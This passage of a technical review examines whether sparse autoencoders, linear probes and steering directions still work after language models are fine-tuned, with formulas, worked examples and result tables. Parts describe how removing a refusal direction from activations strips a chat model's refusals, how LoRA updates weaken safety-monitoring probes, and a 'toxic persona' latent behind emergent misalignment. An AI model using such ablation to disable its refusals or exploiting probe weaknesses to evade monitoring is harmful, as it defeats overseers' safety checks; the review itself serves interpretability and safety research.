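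The low-dimensional drift could have come from a full-rank weight update. Chopra trained all the weights, which normally produces a nearly full-rank update. But if a layer's inputs vary mainly along a few directions, even a full-rank ΔW will move its outputs mainly along a few directions. Changes also accumulate across layers, which may be why the drift was more spread out at layer 22, after 15 more layers of updates.

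At layer 7, a probe at right angles to the strongest drift direction would avoid most of this variance. At layer 22, no single direction accounts for most of the variance, so avoiding the strongest one helps much less. Even at layer 7, such a probe may be unreliable. Chopra removed the average difference before the calculation, so the result excludes any shift common to all tokens, which can still push a probe's scores across its cut-off. The calculation also weights each token by the squared length of its drift, so a few tokens with very large activations could produce a dominant direction on their own.

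Chopra's conclusion that safety training disrupts early layers more than other training does has weak support. It is based on a count of 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The analysis lists ten latents for every drift direction with an unusually large effect on the SAE, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the number of latents that changed. The safety-tuned model, like the other three, drifted most at layer 22 by both cosine measures.

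### Limiting how far the weights turn

If changes in the weights cause the drift, restricting them should reduce it. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that does this for the strongest directions of each weight matrix. Let the columns of U and V be the k strongest output and input directions of the earlier matrix W. During training, the method adds a penalty to the loss for each matrix,

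λ‖Uᵀ ΔW V‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages changes in how the main input directions map to the main output directions, and leaves the rest of the update free. The experiments used k = 768 and λ = 1, on two Qwen models and one Llama model with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on mathematics.

The researchers measured the angles between the spaces spanned by a matrix's 512 strongest output directions before and after fine-tuning, to check whether the main directions had turned. The angles were smaller with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning in most layers of all three models. On most benchmarks, the average activation also stayed closer to the earlier model's with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, though the paper shows this only in plots.

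This is better evidence for a link from weights to activations than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed how the weights could move and then observed a change in the activations. But the penalty also makes the update smaller within the protected block, which should reduce drift with or without rotation, so the result doesn't show that rotation causes the drift.

The 2×2 example from the first section shows that the penalty can miss a turn in the strongest direction. W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), so its strongest direction is the second entry. ΔW has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). With k = 1, the penalty counts only the 0.2 in the bottom right corner, which strengthens that direction without turning it. The penalty ignores the two entries of 0.1, which turn the direction by about 6 degrees. With k = 768, the penalty restricts turns among the protected directions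 but not turns towards unprotected ones.

The researchers also trained models with a penalty on the whole update, but left them out of the comparison of activations. Including such models, with the penalty adjusted to give the same update size, would help separate the effect of size from that of rotation.

The experiments also give a reason to doubt that less drift means less change in behaviour. One alternative tested was dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's training signal by the probability the model gives that token. In Qwen2.5-3B, it often moved the average activation further than ordinary fine-tuning did, yet it preserved more of the model's performance outside mathematics. The average score on six other benchmarks was 47.3 before training, 41.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, 42.8 with the rotation penalty and 43.8 with dynamic fine-tuning. Using the distance between average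 activations to rank the methods by how well they preserved this performance would have given the wrong order. Dynamic fine-tuning may have preserved more because it taught the model less mathematics than the rotation penalty did.

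## Whether sparse autoencoders keep working after fine-tuning

An SAE trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat version's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The clearest failures followed unusually large changes in the weights or activations. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents still have the same functions, and latents chosen using the base model can fail to control the chat model's behavior.

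### Two ways to test an old SAE

The splice test measures how much an SAE's errors worsen the model's predictions. Researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers. The added loss is the resulting increase in the model's average prediction loss. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss on that token rises by about 0.105.

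Some researchers instead report the share of the loss recovered, which compares the splice with setting the activations to zero:

(zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − normal loss).

Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well on this measure. If the normal loss is 1.70 and the zeroed loss is 10.37, an SAE that adds 0.10 to the loss recovers 98.8 percent of the difference, and one that adds 0.30 still recovers 96.5 percent.

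The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) looks only at the activations. It is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always answering with the average activation x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖².

Suppose an activation is a single number with values 2, 4 and 6 on three tokens, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns 2, 5 and 6. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/8, or 0.125. The SAE explains the other 87.5 percent of the variance. An FVU above 1 means that the SAE does worse than returning the average for every token would.

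The two tests can disagree because FVU counts errors in every direction, while the splice test counts only errors that change the model's predictions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presented an earlier set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used added loss as its main measure. It found that added loss was higher for the residual stream than for the outputs of single attention or MLP blocks, even where FVU was about the same. Later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, so small errors there probably raise the loss more.

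### Transfer from base to chat models

An early set of tests from 2024 covered three pairs of base and chat models. The researchers used ordinary text to train an SAE on each model's middle-layer residual stream, then tried each SAE on the other model in the pair. The table compares the base model's SAE with the chat model's SAE when both are applied to the chat model.

| Chat model | Added loss, base SAE | Added loss, own SAE | Variance explained, base SAE | Variance explained, own SAE |
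|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.10 | 0.08 | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | 0.24 | 0.43 | 59.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 6.99 | 0.06 | −1,499% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the base SAE was nearly as good by the splice test but clearly worse by explained variance. It also needed more active latents per token, 126 compared with 101. On Qwen, the base SAE did better on loss than the chat model's own SAE but explained much less of the variance.

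These figures exclude tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which make up less than 1 percent of the total and are mostly the start-of-text marker and some newlines. Squared error gives long vectors a lot of weight, so a few badly reconstructed tokens can dominate the average. With these tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32.2 percent of the variance on Mistral, and the added loss rose to 0.14.

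On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's SAE did not transfer to the chat model. Its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, and the chat model could barely predict text with the SAE spliced in. Looking for a reason, the researchers found that the chat model's weights were unusually far from the base model's. Wang's later figure of 61 percent for this update is consistent with that finding.

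This is one case, and the size of the update was proposed as the explanation only after the SAE failed. Three pairs are also too few to show how large an update must be before transfer starts to fail, or whether something else about the Gemma model caused the failure.

A later comparison used two models fine-tuned for narrower purposes, a Mistral-7B trained on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code. The average cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.965 for the Mistral model and 0.669 for the Gemma model. The base SAE worked reasonably well on the Mistral model and badly on the Gemma model. This is consistent with drift making SAEs fail, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the Python model started from the instruct version of Gemma and inherited the same large update that had already made an SAE fail.

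Gemma 2 behaved much more like Mistral than the first Gemma did. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base model to three layers of the chat model, Gemma 2 9B IT, using 1,024 replies that the chat model had written. The added loss was almost as low as with SAEs trained on the chat model, although the FVU was again higher. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. The base SAEs would miss these new features, which would raise the FVU without raising the loss much.

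### What a low added loss can hide

The splice test compares the model's predictions with the text, not with the model's own predictions without the SAE. This matters for chat models because instruction tuning often makes them worse at predicting ordinary text. Qwen's normal loss rose from 2.29 to 2.99 after chat training. A base SAE may leave out some of what is specific to the chat model, which would move the activations back towards the base model's and improve the predictions. This could be why the base SAE beat the chat model's own SAE on Qwen.

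Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested base SAEs from Gemma Scope on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at five layers, along with copies they had trained further on chat conversations. On harmful requests in the chat format, the model's normal loss was 5.65. Splicing in the base SAE lowered the loss at all five layers, to an average of 5.53. A faithful reconstruction would have left the loss unchanged, so the decrease indicates reconstruction error.

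On replies to ordinary instructions, the base SAEs added 0.15 to the loss on average and the adapted ones added 0.03. Yeo and colleagues considered this difference unimportant for their purposes because they were looking for latents that were active on the prompt. But the base SAEs added five times as much loss, and this difference is hard to see in the share of loss recovered, which was 98 to 99 percent for the base SAEs and 100 percent for the adapted ones.

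They also tested how well each SAE reconstructs the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The reconstruction's cosine with the true direction was 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the adapted one. The component perpendicular to the true direction is therefore about half the reconstruction's length for the base SAE and about a fifth for the adapted one. Someone studying refusal with the base SAE would be working with a noticeably distorted direction, even though that SAE passes the splice test.

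A stricter test would compare the model's predicted probabilities on the same tokens with and without the SAE spliced in. Any difference would then count against the SAE, even one that lowered the loss.

### Old latents in new contexts

Most comparisons of base and chat models change both the model and the kind of text it processes. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs at three depths in the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each SAE on the base model with web text, the base model with chat text, and the chat model with chat text.

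Changing the text raised the FVU by about 5 percentage points, and changing the model raised it by another 2 or 3. So most of the degradation would have happened without any fine-tuning, because the SAE had seen few conversations. For the Qwen2.5 models, both changes caused very little degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9 points better than the base SAEs. The gap might have been larger with equal training, because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs.

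Galichin and colleagues tested whether the SAE transferred so well because the activations hardly changed. They picked out tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, they divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.

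This test isn't very demanding. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20 percent of their squared length. An SAE whose squared error is 10 percent of the squared length would therefore get a ratio of 0.5. But an SAE with no suitable directions for the new activations would have failed, so the result counts against the idea that transfer works only where nothing has changed.

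The two models often had different active latents on the same tokens. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps the 100 strongest latents, so these ratios mean that the two models shared about 18 to 67 active latents.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. This would explain how the old dictionary can reconstruct activations that have moved a long way. But some of the turnover may just come from latents near the cut-off, as with Chopra's latent cosines.

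The best evidence that the shift matters comes from their experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B:

1. They computed the chat model's refusal direction from its activations just before it starts to answer.
2. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's.
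3. From each ranking they took the top latents, up to 64, and combined their decoder directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.
4. They removed the combined direction from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones, and checked the answers.

With 64 latents chosen on the chat model, removing the direction cut the share of safe responses from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. With 64 latents chosen on the base model, removing the direction cut the share of safe responses only to about 70 percent, and adding it caused refusals less than 5 percent of the time.

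Both sets of latents came from the same dictionary and had the same target, but only 5 of the 64 latents picked by the ranking appeared in both. The latents that separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model are mostly not the ones the chat model uses to refuse. A researcher could have kept the SAE and found useful latents by rerunning the ranking on the chat model, but most of the latents on the old list would have been the wrong ones to study.

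Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts. The researchers gave the chat model its usual template and read its activations at the template's last token, but they gave the base model plain text and read its activations at a newline. Running the chat model on plain text as well would help show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

### Latents that seem to be new

Fine-tuning may add new features as well as cause existing ones to drift. A crosscoder is designed to look for these new features. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, so each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations.

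Early crosscoders produced many such chat-only latents, but most were artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced these to the training penalty, which increases with the length of a latent's direction in each model. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by deleting its base direction. Training can also split a concept that both models share into a separate latent for each, since the penalty is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

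To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues calculated how much each chat-only latent's contribution should be scaled to best fit the base model's activations, then divided that by the scaling that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one suggests that both models have it. In Gemma 2 2B, the old kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch and doesn't penalise length, and most of its chat-only latents passed.

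These latents had clear meanings, with some active on harmful instructions, some when the user stated something false, and others on questions about the model's own feelings. To test whether they affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen latents and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They ranked 3,176 latents by how specific they were to the chat model. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half of the ranking closed 50 percent of the gap between the predictions made from the base activations alone and the chat model's normal predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6 percent.

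About 40 percent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only on these tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the top half of the latents. Web text contains few template tokens, so an SAE trained on it has little data on them, and tests on ordinary text can miss the places where chat training matters most.

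Chat-only latents don't necessarily contradict feature drift, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new direction from an old one that has become active in new places, a limitation that Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active on news reports about accidents, and after chat training it also becomes active at the end of harmful requests. On those requests, the base model has no activation along this direction to reconstruct, so the crosscoder can learn a separate latent for them with a base direction of zero. That latent would be specific to the chat model even though its direction already existed in the base model. Comparing the chat-only directions with those in an SAE trained on the base model would help to separate the two cases.

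Reconstruction scores also can't establish whether a sparse autoencoder still works after fine-tuning. In Galichin and colleagues' tests, unexplained variance rose by 2 or 3 points. That is probably too little to come from many strong new features, but it could easily come from a few weak ones, and a weak feature can still control something as important as refusal.

An SAE trained before fine-tuning can still reveal important changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. This fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment.

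They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts and took the top 1,000. They then added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned. Ten latents stood out, and the strongest was one they call the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They could also use its average activation to tell the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

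Here the SAE was useful because it revealed that some of its latents had become active in new contexts. Feature drift predicts that this should work. However, the search covered only latents already in the dictionary, so it couldn't have found a direction that fine-tuning had created. The result shows that old features can account for a large change in behaviour, though they may not account for all of it.

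### How much error a turned subspace adds

Reconstruction gets worse when the activations move out of the directions that the SAE learned. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive how much worse it gets for a simplified SAE that has no thresholds and projects each activation onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace. The best subspace contains the k directions in which the activations vary most.

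Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances of the fine-tuned model's activations along their d main directions, and let aᵢ be the share of direction i that lies inside the old subspace. If aᵢ is 1 the old subspace contains the direction completely, and if it is 0 the old subspace misses it. The shares add up to k. The old subspace captures a variance of Σλᵢaᵢ and the best one captures λ₁ + … + λ_k, so the extra error from keeping the old subspace is

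S = Σ λᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over the top k directions − Σ λᵢaᵢ over the rest.

The first sum is the variance that the old subspace misses, and the second is the variance it captures from less important directions instead. Since the shares add up to k, the total share it loses in the top k directions, s, equals the total it gains in the others. This s is the sum of the squared sines of the k principal angles between the old and new subspaces.

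Each unit lost costs between λ_k and λ₁, and each unit gained gives back between λ_d and λ_{k+1}. This puts the extra error between two multiples of s:

(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) s ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) s.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 1, and an SAE keeps one direction. The best SAE captures the variance of 4 and leaves an error of 1. If fine-tuning turns the main direction by 10 degrees, s is sin²(10°), or about 0.030. Both multiples are 4 − 1 = 3, so the extra error is exactly 3s, or about 0.09. The FVU rises from 20 percent to 21.8 percent. A turn of 20 degrees adds about 0.35, roughly four times as much, and a turn of 90 degrees adds 3.

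Small rotations therefore add little error in this model, which may help explain why SAEs so often keep working after instruction tuning. The bound also implies that a change in the variances alone adds no error, as long as the same k directions still have the largest variances. A real SAE is more sensitive to such changes because its thresholds depend on scale.

The size of the drift doesn't determine the extra error, even in this simple case. The 10-degree turn changes the covariance matrix, which records the variances and their directions, by about 0.52, measured by the largest singular value of the change. If the two variances were instead 4 and 3.5 and swapped places, the matrix would change by only 0.50, but the main direction would turn by 90 degrees and the extra error would be 0.5, more than five times the extra error from the 10-degree turn. When the variances on either side of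 the cut-off are close, a small change in the covariance matrix can replace one direction with another.

With thousands of dimensions, the two multiples can also be far apart. If λ₁ is 100, λ_k is 2, λ_{k+1} is 1 and λ_d is close to zero, the same turn could increase the error by anything from s to about 100s. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why an SAE degrades than for predicting how much.

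### Limiting the change during fine-tuning

If drift makes SAEs fail, less drift should keep them working. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested this on CLIP's image network. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the network's final output before fine-tuning, with 16 latents active per image. They then applied it unchanged to four versions fine-tuned to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

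| Version | CKA with original | FVU of the original SAE | Overlap of active latents with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty on change in activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-based penalty | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After standard fine-tuning, the SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than a constant guess of the average activation. This is a much bigger failure than in most language models, partly because the SAE is applied to the network's output, which fine-tuning changes directly.

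Weight averaging is the most direct test of update size. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models equally halves every entry of ΔW without changing its directions or rank. The SAE's FVU on the averaged model was about half its FVU on the fully fine-tuned one, but the SAE still left 65 percent of the variance unexplained. Update size clearly matters here, and rank can't explain any of the difference. Morelli and colleagues don't report how large the update was relative to the original weights, so the result doesn't establish a safe size.

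The L2 penalty limits the change in activations, not the change in weights. It adds λ‖x′ − x‖² to the loss, where x and x′ are the original and fine-tuned outputs for the same image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept the FVU almost at its original value. The model still learned the task, reaching 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3 percent for the original model and 81.3 percent for standard fine-tuning in earlier work.

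Even so, the overlap of active latents fell to 0.67 with a CKA of 1.00. Morelli and colleagues propose a method that controls the latents more directly, by penalising latents that were inactive in the original model and any change in the activations that the SAE can't express. Compared with the L2 penalty, it gave a slightly lower CKA and a slightly higher FVU, but more of the same latents stayed active. Someone choosing between the two models by CKA or reconstruction error would have picked the one in which more latents had changed.

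### Adapting an old SAE

When an SAE has become stale, researchers can often repair it without starting again. In the 2024 tests on Mistral, they trained the base SAE for a further 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. The chat model's own SAE had needed 800 million, or 160 times as many. With all tokens included, the results on the chat model were:

| SAE | Added loss | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
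|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 0.14 | 32.2% | 170 |
| Base SAE, adapted on 5 million tokens | 0.11 | 65.4% | 86 |
| Chat model's own SAE, 800 million tokens | 0.08 | 69.4% | 101 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to handle the unusually long activations. On Qwen, 2.5 million activations were enough to reduce the added loss from 0.70 to 0.39, below the 0.43 of the chat model's own SAE. The researchers didn't try adapting the SAE for Gemma v1 2B, so it isn't clear whether adaptation would take as little training after such a large update. They also measured only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the adapted latents were still interpretable.

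Gupte and colleagues did look at single latents. They trained Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the model had written in the previous round. They also trained a comparison copy of each model on the same amount of real text. Training on the model's own text differs from instruction tuning, and it damaged the models. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the comparison copy for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. But the drift builds up gradually in this setup, and the comparison copies control for the effect of further training.

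The original SAEs did steadily worse on the models trained on their own text than on the comparison models. In Gemma, SAE performance stayed mostly stable at the early layer, degraded moderately at the middle layer and degraded most at the late layer. In both models, adapting the SAEs after each round removed nearly all of the difference in reconstruction.

Gupte and colleagues then tested how well the latents identify properties of a text, such as its topic, its language or the profession of the person it describes. For each of 35 tasks, they trained probes on the one, two or five most useful latents and on all the latents together. In Pythia, probes on all the latents worked about as well as in the comparison model. Probes on only a few latents did worse, and adapting the SAE didn't fix this. The information was still there but spread over more latents.

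Reconstruction error can't reveal this kind of change. Suppose two latents, z₁ and z₂, describe a plane, and z₁ alone shows whether a text is about sport. Rotating both decoder directions by 45 degrees within the plane gives two new latents, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly as before, and a probe on both can recover z₁, but neither alone indicates sport as well as z₁ did. The SAE's reconstruction loss favours neither pair. The pressure to use few latents may favour one, but not necessarily the one researchers have already labelled.

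The effect isn't universal. In Gemma, adapting the SAE repaired most of the damage to probes on a few latents, and tests that switched off selected latents gave mixed results in both models. Gupte and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance. They also trained Gemma entirely in bf16, which may have rounded away some small weight changes, so the two models are hard to compare directly.

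Adapting the autoencoder can restore reconstruction with little compute, but researchers need to check the latents' labels separately. Before relying on labels from the earlier model, they can re-examine the text that activates each important latent, or repeat the few-latent probes on tasks with known answers.

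## Whether probes and directions keep working after fine-tuning

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model usually works about as well in the chat model built from it. Fine-tuning a chat model further with LoRA can harm probes more, and in one benchmark it noticeably weakened more than 40 percent of them. The activations nearly always still contained the information, but the old probes no longer aligned with it. Steering directions transfer less reliably than probes, and a refusal direction found in the base model often has little effect on the chat model.

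### Building a direction or a probe

A difference-of-means direction, t, is one class's average activation minus the other's. For example, if true statements have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1) and false statements have (1, 0) and (3, 2), the averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1), so t is (2, 0). The dot product x·t scores a new activation x.

A logistic probe instead learns its direction through training. It turns the score w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and training adjusts w and b to give the labelled examples high probabilities for their correct labels, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The resulting direction can differ from the difference of means. If the class means differ by the same amount in two entries of x but one entry is much noisier, the difference of means weights both equally, while the logistic probe relies mostly on the less noisy one.

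Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A small rotation of the direction between two classes lowers a frozen probe's AUC only slightly. Suppose each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two average scores are d apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If fine-tuning rotates the direction between the classes by an angle θ, and each class's activations are spread equally in all directions, the frozen probe keeps a separation of d cos θ. With d = 2, its AUC starts at 0.92 and falls to 0.89 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 0.76 after 60 degrees and 0.5 after 90 degrees. A new probe trained after fine-tuning would score 0.92 at each angle, because the classes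 are still as far apart as before.

The cut-off is more fragile. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags any request that scores above 2.33, which includes 1 percent of the harmless ones. If fine-tuning adds 1 to the score of every request, harmful or harmless, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags 9 percent of the harmless requests.

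### From a base model to its successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured both the rotation and the loss. Tsatsos trained a logistic probe on each of four base models using XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The rotation in the table is the angle between the difference-of-means directions before and after fine-tuning.

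| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on base | AUC on successor | AUC of a new probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 34° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
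| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, partly because the successors separate the two classes better, which offsets some of the loss from rotation. A new probe beat the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

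On the distilled models, the frozen probes also kept more of the separation than the cosine rule predicts, 88 to 98 percent compared with a predicted 82 to 86 percent. Some of the rotation may be movement at right angles to w, which doesn't change a probe's scores. On the chat models, some results were above the prediction and others were below it. In the distilled models, directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

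It's less clear what these probes detect. On a second set of prompts, the base probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful. Part of what carries over may be a sensitivity to alarming words, which fine-tuning is unlikely to remove.

Truthfulness directions carry over just as well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version and a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. They built difference-of-means probes from five sets of simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and tested them on a sixth. On the instruct model, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the instruct model's own probe.

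The base model's direction also worked for steering the instruct model. Du and colleagues added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, to make the model call a false statement true or a true one false. They measured how far this moved the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. The instruct model's own direction achieved a share of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's direction came within 0.04 of the instruct model's result on every test set.

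Probes can recover answers that a chat model won't give. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict a base model's answers to questions that its instruction-tuned version refuses. On many of these questions, the same probes predicted the answers the tuned model gave when jailbroken, so instruction tuning had not erased the information.

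### Refusal directions

Du and colleagues got a very different result for refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, choosing the layer and token position that worked best. To suppress refusals, they removed the direction from the activations at every layer, replacing each activation x with x − (r·x)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1. To cause refusals, they added the direction to the activations at the layer it came from. The table shows how often each model refused.

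| Model | Harmful requests: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

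The base model's direction had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B IT. But removing the base direction from the small Qwen model worked nearly as well as removing the model's own direction. Adding the base direction to the supervised Llama model made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, though Du and colleagues suggest that this model may simply be more prone to refuse.

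The Llama base and instruct directions also had a low cosine similarity. Part of the difference may arise because Du and colleagues read the base direction at the fourth-last token and the instruct direction at the last token. But they used the same layer and position in both Gemma models, and the base direction still transferred poorly. More fundamentally, base Llama refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harmfulness.

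### LoRA updates to a chat model

Duan tested later updates to two chat models, Gemma 2 2B IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four logistic probes on the last token of the prompt. Three of the probes detected harmful prompts, personal data and high-stakes situations (in synthetic examples). The fourth, the "refusal-compliance" probe, detected the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Duan applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model in fewer bits. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusals and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Another three were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a refusal adapter trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model quantised to 4 bits.

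With six layers and five training samples per probe, this makes 2,880 combinations, or "cells". Duan could test only 2,520 of them because some quantised versions didn't exist for Gemma.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
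| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

This is direct evidence against the idea that a low-rank update is safe. Quantisation rounds almost every weight, and rounding errors have little structure, so the change should be close to full rank. Yet quantisation barely affected the probes, while updates limited to rank 16 caused most of the damage. Duan doesn't report the size of the updates, so the benchmark can't show whether size would have predicted the damage better than rank.

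The kind of probe mattered as much as the kind of update:

| Probe | Median AUC before updates | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

A third of the cells in each row are quantisation cells, where large drops were rare. In over 80 percent of the fine-tuning cells, the personal-data probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more. That probe was the weakest to begin with, and one of the adapters had trained the models to handle personal data differently. Duan also suggests that such fine details may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning moves more easily.

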